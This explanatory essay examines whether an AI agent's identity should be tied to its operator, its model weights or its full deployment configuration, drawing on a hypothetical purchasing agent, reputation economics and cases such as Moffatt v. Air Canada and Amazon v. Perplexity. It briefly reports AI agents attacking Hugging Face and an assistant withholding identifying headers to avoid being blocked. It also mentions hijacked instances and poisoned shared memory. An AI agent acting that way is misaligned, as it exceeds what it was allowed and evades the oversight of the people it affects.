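# Tying an AI agent's identity to its operator, its model weights or its deployment configuration

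## What is an AI agent made of, and what can its identity be tied to?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and the program around the model carries them out, for instance by searching a catalogue or placing an order. Some agents deal with counterparties, meaning people, firms or other agents that did not build them, cannot see inside them and must decide whether to trust them. A counterparty will want to know which agent it is dealing with, and whether an agent that appears under the same name next month is the same one. These questions are usually easy to answer for people, because a person keeps the same body. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of how people identify agents and where the methods fail, observe that fingerprint checks, passports and employment records all rely on this bodily continuity. An agent has no such continuity,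 because anyone who holds its files can copy them and its owner can replace any part of it overnight.

### The parts and the people

The model does the reasoning. It consists of an architecture, which defines the calculations, and weights, the numbers set during training. By itself, a model only turns text into more text. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from the AI model host Hugging Face, describes an agent as a model plus everything around it that lets it act.

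Besides its model weights, an agent has a system prompt, tools and a scaffold. The system prompt is fixed text, placed at the start of every call to the model, that sets out the agent's role and limits. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a search or a payment. The scaffold is the program that assembles the model's input, finds tool requests in its output, runs them, returns the results to the model and repeats until the task ends. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, uses both "scaffold" and "harness" for every fixed part of an agent other than the weights, including the system prompt. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the prompt, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. Below, "scaffold" means only the program. The system prompt and the tools are treated as separate parts because an operator can change one without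 changing the others.

Many agents also have a memory of notes and records that is stored outside the weights and outlasts a single session. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent named Ada, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, a model that has no memory between sessions. Ada's builders keep its character in a document that lists eleven values and a manner of speaking, and they insert the same identity sentence, byte for byte, at every call. They call the design model-agnostic because none of this alters the weights, so in principle another model could replace Sonnet. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) goes further and locates the lasting agent in an identity record, a private memory, and a versioned "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies. On this view the model, the harness and the host machine only run the agent. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark,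 adopts the same division and tests different models against one fixed identity. Each run starts with a fresh private state, so the benchmark does not follow a single agent through a change of model.

An agent also has safeguards and settings. Safeguards are checks around the model, such as a filter on its output or a rule that a human must approve spending above a set limit. Settings include the amount of randomness in the model's choices and the numerical precision of its calculations. A deployment configuration consists of the model and its system prompt, tools, scaffold, safeguards and settings.

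A configuration can run in many copies at once, and each running copy, with its own context and task, is an instance. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance by its context window (the text the model has in view) and the user who started it, which makes it roughly one chat session. If the user asks for an answer again and gets a different one, that counts as a new instance, because the two conversations can then diverge. The paper draws the line this finely because two instances of one system can behave differently when their users instruct them differently or an attacker has hijacked one of them, and someone investigating an incident needs to know which instance was involved.

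Several parties are involved with an AI agent. The developer trained the model. The host runs the model on its machines and usually sells access to it. The operator runs the agent and is legally responsible for it, and the user gives it tasks. One company can fill all four roles, or four different companies can fill them. Chan and colleagues describe a chain in which one firm runs a system for a second, which modifies it and serves it to a third. They use "deployer" for any organisation that runs AI systems for users, which can include both the host and the operator. A counterparty at the end of such a chain may have heard of only one of the firms in it.

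### Names, hashes and signatures

An identifier is a label that picks out one thing. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds that the label is never assigned to anything else within a given context. For AI, Chan and colleagues suggest a two-part label, with one part shared by all instances of a system and the other unique to each instance. Other information, such as test results or a history of incidents, can then be attached to the label as attributes.

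A credential is a set of claims that an issuer makes about a subject. A driving licence, for example, is a set of claims by a licensing authority about a driver. The web standard *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025) specifies a digital version that lets a recipient confirm who issued the claims and detect tampering. It notes that a credential can pass every cryptographic check and still contain a false claim, so the recipient has to decide separately whether to believe the issuer.

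Tying an identity to an AI agent relies mostly on two cryptographic tools. The first is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file of any size. The functions in NIST's secure hash standard produce fingerprints of 160 to 512 bits. The 160-bit function, SHA-1, is no longer safe against forgery, since researchers in 2017 made two different files with the same fingerprint. Nobody knows a feasible way to do that with the longer hashes, and any change to the input will, with very high probability, change the fingerprint. Comparing these longer hashes therefore shows whether two files are identical, but not how much they differ, because flipping a single bit of a model's weights and completely retraining the model both produce a new hash with no visible relation to the old one.

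The second is the digital signature. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. A certificate authority binds an identifier, such as a name, to a public key by issuing a signed certificate. NIST notes that signatures do not by themselves protect against replay, so a third party can record a signed message and send it again later. This matters for an agent because it may present the same proof to hundreds of strangers.

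A firm can tie an agent's identity to both itself and the agent's files by hashing the files and signing the hash. A supplier can then confirm that the firm vouched for those exact files. Confirming that those files are producing the answers the supplier is receiving is a separate, harder problem.

### Three candidate anchors

An identifier for an agent needs a rule for when it carries over and when it lapses. An anchor supplies the rule: it is the thing to which a scheme ties the identifier, so that the identifier stays the same only as long as that thing does. (The word has other uses nearby. NIST's "trust anchor" is a key that people trust without another party vouching for it, and in *Identity Is More Than Recall* an anchor is a file, memory record or other carrier of an agent's identity.)

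The first candidate is the operator, the person or firm legally responsible for the agent. An identifier tied to the operator might use a company registration number, and it lasts as long as the company does. The second is the model, identified by a weight hash, which is a fingerprint of the weight files. The third is the whole deployment configuration, identified by a deployment digest. This is a hash of a list of all the configuration's parts, so changing any part changes the digest.

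Otsuka and colleagues instead separate four types of non-human identity because, they argue, people who confuse them end up with tools that don't fit their problem. The table lists the four types, with a last column added here to show the nearest of the three anchors.

| Type of identity | What it picks out | Typical artifact | How long it lasts | Nearest anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model: weights, architecture, origin | Weight hash, or a model card (a published description of the model) | Until someone retrains the model | Weight hash |
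| Agent | A configured deployment: system prompt, persona, tools | Hash of the system prompt, or an agent card (a published description of the agent) | A session or task | Deployment configuration |
| Workload | One running process on one machine | A short-lived certificate for that process | Very briefly | None |
| Delegated | Permission to act for a person or organisation | An access token | As long as the permission | Operator |

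Only the first row matches neatly. As Otsuka and colleagues say, two firms that run the same weights have the same identity at the model level, even if their agents behave quite differently.

The agent row covers less than the deployment configuration. Its typical artifact is a hash of the system prompt, which would stay the same if someone put a different model underneath that prompt. A deployment digest would change because it also covers the model. The lifetime in the agent row, a session or a task, also looks short for business use, where a firm may well leave one configuration in place for months.

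Workload identity doesn't correspond to any of the anchors because it lasts only as long as the process. If a supplier's trust depended on it, the supplier would no longer recognize the agent after a restart. Workload identity is still useful as the certificate a program presents when it opens a connection, and the program can send a claim about its operator or configuration along with it. Otsuka and colleagues stress that such a certificate authenticates the container but doesn't establish what the program inside will do next.

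Delegated identity has been described as "not a peer type", since a model, an agent or a workload can each carry a delegated permission. It is linked to the operator because an agent has no legal personhood, so the chain of authority has to end at a human being or an organisation that does. But a permission identifies the operator only loosely. It covers certain actions and then expires, while the operator remains, and the person who granted it may have been a user who does not operate the agent.

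### A purchasing agent and six changes

A hypothetical case illustrates the choice of anchor. A small firm builds pumps and uses an agent to order parts from a few dozen suppliers. The firm, which is the operator, rents the model from the vendor that developed and hosts it. The vendor also publishes the weights, so other hosts can serve the same model. The system prompt contains the firm's requirements and the agent's spending limit. The agent has tools to search catalogues, write to suppliers and submit orders, and its memory stores past prices and delivery times. Ten instances may be bargaining with ten suppliers at the same time. One of those suppliers, a bearing maker, has filled the agent's orders for a year without trouble and now ships to it on thirty days' credit.

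Over the following year, six things happen:

1. The firm edits the system prompt.
2. The firm adds a payment tool, so that the agent can now send money as well as place orders.
3. The firm fine-tunes the model on its own past orders, which means training it a little further and so altering the weights.
4. The vendor replaces the model with its next version.
5. The firm moves to another host, which serves the same model at lower numerical precision, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory and money.
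6. The owners sell the firm, and nothing technical changes.

The bearing maker has had a year of good experience with an agent under one name. It needs to know whether the agent is still the same one, and after which of these changes, if any, that past experience is no longer a guide to how the agent will behave.

An identifier tied to the operator stays the same through the first five changes, even though the agent ends up with different weights and the ability to spend money by itself. Whether the sixth change, the sale, affects it depends on what is sold. A buyer of the firm's shares acquires the same legal company, while a buyer of its assets moves the agent to a different company. A weight hash stays the same through the new prompt, the payment tool and the sale, but changes with the fine-tuning and the new version. It also changes with the move to a new host, because storing the weights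 in fewer bits produces a different file, even though the host will advertise the model under the same name. A deployment digest changes with each of the first five changes, and would change even if someone corrected a comma in the prompt. It stays the same through the sale, although the people who decide whether the bearing maker gets paid may all be new.

Chan and colleagues hold that a system should get a new identifier when its underlying model changes, and that a fine-tuned system should also get one, with a link back to the original. Official bodies have been more tentative. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public whether agent identities should be tied "to specific hardware, software, or organizational boundaries", how to enforce the tie, and whether the information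 attached to an identity should be fixed or last only for a task. The paper drew over 600 formal responses and NIST is planning a demonstration project, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's notice for a conference session on the results. The concept paper limits that project at first to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation can see and control them. It leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later, and the pump firm's agent is an outside agent to the bearing maker.

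## What does a counterparty need an identity to tell it?

The bearing maker ships parts to the pump firm's agent and then waits thirty days for its money. It is safer if it has the name of a party that has money and that a court can reach, so it knows whom to bill, and if necessary sue, when a deal goes wrong. It is also safer if it knows whether the agent placing today's order is the one that built up the good record, so it can judge whether the deal is likely to go right.

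### Redress and prediction

Redress is compensation after a harm. It usually brings some deterrence too, because an operator who expects to pay for failures has a reason to prevent them. Deterrence works on the people and firms behind an agent because they have money to lose. A language model has none, although a legal threat in its prompt may well change what it writes.

A counterparty needs to predict how the agent will behave in the next deal and, separately, to know who will pay if the deal fails. A claim about the agent's configuration has to be true when the deal is made, while a claim about the operator has to hold up after the harm, perhaps years later in court.

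Economists who study sellers make a similar distinction. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, separate hidden information from hidden action. A chef's talent is hidden information, and diners learn about it from past meals. Secretly buying cheap ingredients is hidden action, and the fear of losing future business discourages it. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, reserves "reputation" for beliefs about what a party is and "trust" for expectations about what it will do.

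A chef's talent and diligence belong to the same person, but an AI agent's ability and the care taken in running it can have different sources. Its ability depends mostly on the model and the rest of the configuration, while the operator decides whether to test an update, cap the agent's spending or read its logs. An identifier that tracks either the configuration or the operator may therefore reveal very little about the other.

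### What Chan and colleagues would put in an ID

The IDs that Chan and colleagues propose are meant to serve both needs. An ID could include past incidents, test results, the agent's context (its system prompt and memory) and its links to other instances, such as any it has created. Most of these help predict what the agent will do, while the links help an investigator find the person responsible.

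In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent creates sub-agents, possibly hosted by different companies, to make the calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The paper concedes that the police might find them anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs would mostly save time. The scheme also works only if the sub-agents present IDs. Unless the telephone company required IDs, a scammer could avoid presenting them by running the sub-agents on his own machines.

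The paper attaches IDs to instances so that an ID carries information about whatever could causally affect the interaction. Two chat sessions on one system don't affect each other unless they communicate or share something, such as a bank account. The pump firm's ten instances share a memory, so a false entry planted through one could mislead the rest. The paper's working definition of an instance leaves memory aside.

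An instance that exists for a single negotiation also has no history to predict from, so in practice most of the useful record has to come from the system or from earlier instances. The paper's tentative list of what to include reflects this: a system card (a published description of the system and its tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of the instances this one descends from or has created. The operator's name isn't a separate item on that list, though the paper mentions the deployer's name as a possible attribute. It reserves the user's identity for high-stakes settings, perhaps visible only to the authorities. That reasonably protects a private person, but a supplier with an unpaid invoice needs the name of whoever owes the money.

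An ID is also useless if the recipient can't rely on it. Chan and colleagues list four necessary conditions for reliance: nobody altered the ID in transit, its claimed author wrote it, it belongs to the instance presenting it, and the recipient trusts the author. Even if all four hold, the contents may be wrong. They point out that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card.

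### Why strangers distrust a new name

A record deters bad behaviour only if its owner can't abandon it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses what happens when anyone can switch to a new name for free. It was written with online auctions and support forums in mind, but an operator can relaunch an agent under a new name just as easily.

In their model, a large population meets in random pairs each period. At the end of each period, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and is replaced by as many newcomers. Each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if both cooperate but each does better by cheating. Two cooperators get 1 each and two cheats get 0. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old player with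 a new name.

If names are fixed, players can sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who misbehaved in the previous period and cooperating with everyone else. This threat doesn't work when players can freely change names, because a player can cheat, gain the extra payoff of 1 and return with a clean record. The players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence by anyone. In theory this sustains cooperation, but one malicious player or one accidental mistake would end it for everybody.

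A sturdier solution is for newcomers to pay dues. Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and the newcomers put up with it. The dues have to be large enough to cancel the gain of 1 from cheating and starting again. When dues apply, a newcomer who meets an established player gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. A newcomer who meets another newcomer merely misses the extra 1 that an established player would have taken. In a large population where mistakes are rare, the average loss is 2 − α, and a player who cheats is still around to suffer it with probability 1 − α. Established players therefore have to cheat newcomers with probability

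1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α)).

If a tenth of the players leave each period (α = 0.1), this is about 58%. The average payoff per period is 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95, compared with 1 when names are fixed.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better when the population is large, mistakes occasionally happen and α is below 0.3. It is therefore rational to distrust newcomers when names are free, though this puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. They suggest, for example, that a new buyer on eBay may have to wait for a cheque to clear before the seller ships. A supplier that asks an unknown agent to pay in advance is doing much the same. So would a website that followed Chan and colleagues' suggestion to serve agents without IDs but limit how many requests they can make.

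An alternative is to charge for names. In a simpler model, Cabral considers a seller who can save e by delivering a product that doesn't work, and who values a payment next period at a fraction δ of its value today. The seller stays honest only if starting a new name costs more than e/δ, which is the saving from one fraud plus interest. But Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee large enough to deter rich players will keep poor ones out. For example, a fee that would trouble a multinational might be more than the pump firm could pay.

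Their preferred remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who a person is and certifies one pseudonym for that person in a given arena, such as one auction site. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it, so even the intermediary cannot connect it to the person. People can still use uncertified names, but others will distrust them. In the model, this restores the cooperation that fixed names allow. For an AI agent, such a certificate would stop an operator from swapping a bad record for a clean one. This would deter misconduct through reputation, but the bearing maker would have no legal redress because it still would not know whom to sue.

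### When the name stays and the firm changes

Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, studied the reverse problem, in which a good name survives but someone else now uses it. In his model, a firm's only asset is its name, which sums up its past results. Firms differ in quality, and clients cannot see a firm's quality or a change of owner. Tadelis showed that under these assumptions firms will always trade names, whether the economy has a known end or goes on forever. He also showed that there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names, because clients would then pay a good firm's price to anyone who held a good name, and bad firms would want to buy good names too.

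A traded name still carries some information. In Friedman and Resnick's summary of the model, the signal is weaker because names can pass from more skilled to less skilled holders. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) analyses a later version with short-lived clients and successive generations of owners, in which the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

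Trade in names may even do some good, since an owner who hopes to sell a name has a reason to behave well until retirement. Tadelis examines this incentive in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2001). But Filipovich (2000) found that in several model economies with imperfectly informed buyers, trade in names brought no improvement and could make outcomes worse.

The sale of the pump firm fits Tadelis's model closely if the bearing maker doesn't hear about it. The vendor's replacement of the AI model fits less well because nobody buys the name, so the results about which firms buy good names don't apply. But the bearing maker has the same difficulty in both cases, because it is using a record earned by one thing to forecast the behaviour of another. Lending an ID has a similar effect. Chan and colleagues note that the holder of an ID could lend it out, although the borrower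 might do lasting damage to its reputation.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much an unseen replacement could matter, and how that compares with knowing the operator. Suppose the bearing maker describes its uncertainty about a new agent's failure rate per deal with a Beta(1, 9) distribution. A Beta(a, b) distribution spreads belief over all possible rates and has a mean of a/(a + b), so the bearing maker starts by expecting 10% of deals to fail. Each failure adds one to a, and each clean deal adds one to b. After 190 clean deals, its belief is Beta(1, 199), with a mean of 0.5%.

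Now suppose there is a 20% chance that someone has since replaced the agent unseen, and that the replacement is a fresh draw from the original distribution. The predicted failure rate becomes

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%.

That is almost five times the earlier figure, and most of it comes from the possible replacement.

Let a failed deal lose 10,000. If the bearing maker has verified that the agent is unchanged but doesn't know the operator, and so recovers nothing, its expected loss is 50. If it knows the operator but can't tell whether the agent has changed, its expected loss is 240(1 − r), where r is the probability of recovering the money. The two are equal when r is about 0.79. The more likely an unseen replacement is, the better the chance of recovery has to be before knowing the operator is worth as much as verification:

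| Chance of unseen replacement | Predicted failure rate | Expected loss without recovery | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.975% | 97.5 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 2.4% | 240 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 5.25% | 525 | 0.90 |

The bearing maker can also watch how the agent performs. A fresh agent would get through ten deals without a failure about 47% of the time, and the old one about 95%. After ten more deals without a failure, the chance that the agent was replaced falls from 20% to about 11%, and the predicted failure rate falls to about 1%, provided nobody changes the agent again in the meantime. If the bearing maker keeps those ten orders small, it gets much of the benefit of verification at little risk.

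This model's most important omission is that liability affects how careful an operator is. In the model, r affects only who bears a loss, but an operator who expects to pay may also test a new AI model before switching to it or have a person approve large orders. If such care halved the average failure rate of replacements to 5%, the predicted rate would fall to 1.4% and the break-even r to about 0.64. An operator nobody can trace has less reason to take care, and even an unchanged agent may do worse if its operator stops checking its orders.

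Other assumptions are doubtful. A replacement need not be a fresh draw, since the vendor's next model may be better than the last and a small edit to the prompt may change almost nothing. The right figure therefore depends on how much behaviour shifts. The chance of recovery also varies, because a firm that fails to pay has often run out of money. The calculation treats all deals as alike, but a dishonest operator could build up a record on 190 small orders and then default on a large one. Verifying the agent's files would not protect against that, because the people who run the firm decide whether to pay the invoice.

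## What does tying identity to the operator tell a counterparty, and what does it leave out?

The bearing maker depends on the people who run the pump firm for payment, so it has good reason to want the agent's identity tied to them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity binding" for authenticating the legal identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or to particular actions. The paper compares this to a car's number plate, which leads through a registry to a driver. The link can be useful even if the named party isn't wholly to blame. For example, an employee may have set the agent its task and a manager may have reviewed its actions, while the company employs them both.

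### From a company to a signed order

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build the link out of login systems that are already in wide use. One is OAuth 2.0, the protocol that allows a calendar service to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The other is OpenID Connect, which adds a signed statement about who the user is. Their scheme starts with a human user. With the pump firm in the user's place, it would work roughly like this:

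1. An identity provider checks who the firm is, for instance by comparing its documents with the company register and confirming that the applicant may act for it.
2. The firm creates a pair of keys, and the provider signs an ID token that links the firm's legal identity to its public key.
3. The firm registers the agent, which gets a key of its own and an agent-ID token. This token holds an identifier and, optionally, a description of the system and its limitations.
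4. The firm signs a delegation token. It contains hashes of the other two tokens, the actions the firm permits, an expiry date and an address where anyone can check whether the firm has revoked it.
5. The agent presents the tokens with its order. The bearing maker checks the signatures, dates and limits, then sends a fresh random number for the agent to sign with its own key. Without that last check, anyone who had copied the tokens could pose as the agent.

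If every check succeeds, the bearing maker knows that a provider it trusts has vouched for a particular company, and that the holder of the company's key authorised this agent to place orders of this kind. How much this helps the bearing maker seek redress depends on the identity at the start of the chain. South and colleagues allow that to be a robust digital identity, an account inside an organisation or just an email account. An email account would help the bearing maker recognise a returning customer but wouldn't identify anyone it could sue.

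South and colleagues recommend writing the delegation token's permissions mainly as machine-readable rules about resources, such as which accounts or folders the agent can use. Ordinary software can enforce these rules even if an attacker has tricked the model. Plain-English instructions are easier to write and cover more situations, but South and colleagues consider them too ambiguous to be the only control.

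An agent with a genuine delegation may also lack authority for a particular order. The purchasing manager who signed the delegation may have left the firm, or ten instances of the agent may each place an order within the spending limit but together exceed it. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking every transaction against the organisation's versioned record of what its staff and agents may do. Before the agent can act, the system sets aside part of the total limit and issues a single-use credential, so two instances cannot spend the same allowance.

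### How the law assigns an agent's acts

A chain of signatures is evidence, but a court still has to decide whether the company at the top is liable. In its guide *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to rely on agency law, product liability, contracts and statutes, because an AI agent can't pay damages or appear in court.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) opens with the common-law definition of agency, in which a principal consents to another person, the agent, acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent can then change the principal's legal position, for instance by committing the principal to a contract. Software isn't a person, so the definition doesn't literally cover it. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the law should still treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because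 a company must honour contracts that its human agents sign in its name.

An agent's authority can be actual or apparent. According to *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on customer-service chatbots, a chatbot's actual authority comes from the scripts and rules a business gives it, and its apparent authority comes from what the business leads customers to believe it can do. Apparent authority protects outsiders, who would otherwise have to investigate every agent before dealing with it. South and colleagues expect signed delegations to reduce the need for apparent authority, since a counterparty could check the agent's real permissions. Being able to check may sometimes work against the counterparty. If the limit in the pump firm's token is 20,000 and the agent orders parts for 50,000, a bearing maker that read the token will struggle to argue that the order looked authorised.

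Harm outside a contract falls under tort law. Under a rule called respondeat superior, employers are liable for torts their employees commit at work. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that this rule applies only if the employee has committed a tort. An AI agent currently has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it cannot commit one. O'Keefe proposes solving this by imposing legal duties on AI agents without necessarily giving them rights.

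A simpler solution is to ask whether the company itself was careless, as the Civil Resolution Tribunal did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the reply and bought two tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund.

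Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". (Schneier and Sanders attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is the tribunal's paraphrase.) Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

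The tribunal never had to decide whether a chatbot can be an agent in law or commit a tort, so O'Keefe's problem did not arise. But *Moffatt* is a modest precedent, because it is a small-claims decision in which the airline neither explained its main argument nor produced the contract terms it relied on. Nobody disputed whose chatbot it was, because it was on the airline's own website. The pump firm's agent approaches the bearing maker from outside, so the bearing maker would first have to prove whose agent it was. A signed delegation would help it do that.

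Astris Law's *AI Agent Liability* reports that Australian and overseas courts have consistently treated an automated system's conduct as that of the business that deployed it. For example, an Australian court held the hotel site Trivago liable for conduct that included its ranking algorithm. Willison (2026) notes that Schneier and Sanders were writing about a recent German ruling that made Google liable for errors in its AI Overviews, the summaries it places in search results. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan explains that a California statute, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

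### Whose name belongs in the credential?

The pump firm is an easy case. It gives the agent its tasks, sets its limits and receives the parts, so it owes the money no matter who trained or hosts the model. In other cases control is divided. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, describes control of today's agents as fragmented among developers, hosts and providers. This makes agency law harder to apply, because it depends on identifying a principal with a right of control.

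*Amazon v. Perplexity* shows how hard it can be to decide whether an agent's operator is the company that supplies it or the person who uses it. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an AI assistant. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that when a user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the store, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US federal anti-hacking law.

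In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop its AI assistant from accessing Amazon. The court held that a user's consent could not replace Amazon's permission, according to the Harvard JOLT Digest. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order. On the evidence before them, the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges' description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

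The ruling does not protect every company that supplies an agent. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and according to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that the opinion encourages courts to examine what a software provider does for its users, and that past some undefined point the provider would become the legally relevant actor. The court might well have decided differently if Perplexity had run the browser on its own servers. In another case, according to PYMNTS, a court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on an agency theory against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants.

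Which name a credential should carry depends partly on the claim. A credential with only the user's name would have been enough for Amazon's access claim, but possibly not for a claim in tort. For a supplier deciding whether to trade, the most useful name is that of the party responsible for the deal. This is usually the operator, though a consumer whose agent buys a pair of shoes will probably owe the price personally. The developer's name may help the supplier judge the agent's ability, but the supplier is unlikely to collect an unpaid invoice from a developer that has promised it nothing. Chan and colleagues note that identity binding could also cover parties that assume some of the responsibility, such as an insurer.

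One operator's name may not be enough when agents hire other agents. Srinivasan considers an agent from one company that passes a task to a second company's agent, which then calls on a third company's, and the combination, which no person chose, causes harm. AB 316 stops all three companies from blaming the AI but doesn't settle which of them pays, and a court can't divide the fault without knowing what passed between the agents. Srinivasan therefore wants the law to require a record at every handoff, showing which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. For a creditor, the record would need to include the operator too. Current practice falls well short of this. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) observe in *Who Governs the Machine?* that agents pass instructions and credentials along chains, and that organisations rarely verify these chains cryptographically or explicitly assign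 responsibility within them.

### Reliable for debts, weak for forecasts

An operator's identity stays the same through every technical update. If the pump firm replaces its model in April, it still owes for the bearings its agent ordered in March, and the bearing maker can claim the money without proving which model placed the order. The firm may, however, have to sign a new delegation when it changes the model. In South and colleagues' scheme, the delegation token contains a hash of the agent-ID token, so a new delegation is needed if the agent-ID token describes the model.

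This durability makes the operator's identity a poor guide to how the agent will behave. The operator's record helps somewhat, since a firm that tested its last update carefully will probably do the same with the next one. But a large operator may run many different agents. Suppose it runs 100 that each handle the same number of deals. If 99 of them fail in 0.5% of deals and one fails in 10%, the operator's overall failure rate is about 0.6%, which gives a counterparty dealing with the bad agent no warning.

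Even for redress, a verified name is useful only to the extent that a creditor can collect from the operator. Someone could set up a company with 5,000 in the bank, use an agent to order 10,000 worth of parts on credit from each of forty suppliers, resell the parts and disappear with the proceeds. The company is registered and every signature is valid, but the 5,000 covers 1.25% of the debts. Suppliers face much the same problem when an honest firm goes bankrupt.

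Shell companies also serve as cheap pseudonyms. If incorporation costs little, a dishonest owner can abandon one company and start another, as the players in Friedman and Resnick's model discard a name after cheating. Verifying the owners as well as the company would make this harder, though an owner can recruit someone else to sign the papers.

A foreign operator may have plenty of money but be hard to collect from. The tribunal's order in *Moffatt* was enforceable through a provincial court, whereas a supplier with a judgment against a company abroad usually needs a court there to recognise it. For an order worth a few thousand, getting that recognition may cost more than the debt. A deposit, a bank guarantee or an insurer's promise to pay would reassure the bearing maker more than another check on the company's name.

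### Agents that present no credential

All of this assumes that the agent presents its credential. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string, a line of text in a web request, that would have revealed its assistant and let Amazon block it. A website can refuse visitors without credentials, but if it also serves people, it has to tell them apart from agents, and Chan and colleagues note that the puzzles usually used for this tend to be unreliable.

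Refusing entry doesn't help against an agent that breaks in, and someone then has to investigate to find the operator. Agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. This was a week after the attack ended, even though OpenAI was one of the best-known companies in the field and was investigating its own agents. An operator with poor records, or a reason to keep quiet, could have left the victim waiting much longer.

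Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) asks who is liable if an agentic system running on its own hacks someone. The Perplexity ruling gives little guidance, because a user in that case had asked the assistant to shop.

Attribution might be quicker if it didn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents a dedicated block of internet addresses, which might serve as IDs. An agent would find it harder to hide an address that its host assigns than to withhold a token, though it could still escape notice by sending its traffic through someone else's machine.

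### Names in escrow

Identity binding also reduces privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people's safety, deter whistleblowers and discourage the expression of new ideas. These concerns are weaker for a company already named in a public register than for a private person using an agent to contact a journalist. South and colleagues warn that, in their own design, an identity provider that mediates every check can track which services each agent deals with.

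The main reply is that an operator can be identifiable without being publicly named. Chan and colleagues propose that a trusted intermediary hold the name and reveal it when necessary, much as internet providers can share customer information in response to a criminal investigation. Until then, the counterparty might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent. The pump firm's intermediary could certify that a solvent company in the bearing maker's country operates the agent, and promise to release the company's name if an invoice remains unpaid for sixty days.

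That would probably satisfy most suppliers, but they and the operators would then have to trust the intermediary. A single leak could expose all of its customers. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name and under what conditions. If the intermediary insists on a court order, a supplier with a small claim may decide the name isn't worth the expense. If it accepts a simple complaint, someone who wants to harass an operator can get the name by inventing an unpaid invoice.

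Privacy can also weaken reputation. South and colleagues mention the safeguard of using a different pseudonym with each service, so that services can't combine their records. The bearing maker then couldn't learn that the pump firm had failed to pay a steel supplier last month unless the intermediary kept a record of defaults and shared it.

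## Can an agent have an identity of its own, apart from its operator and its parts?

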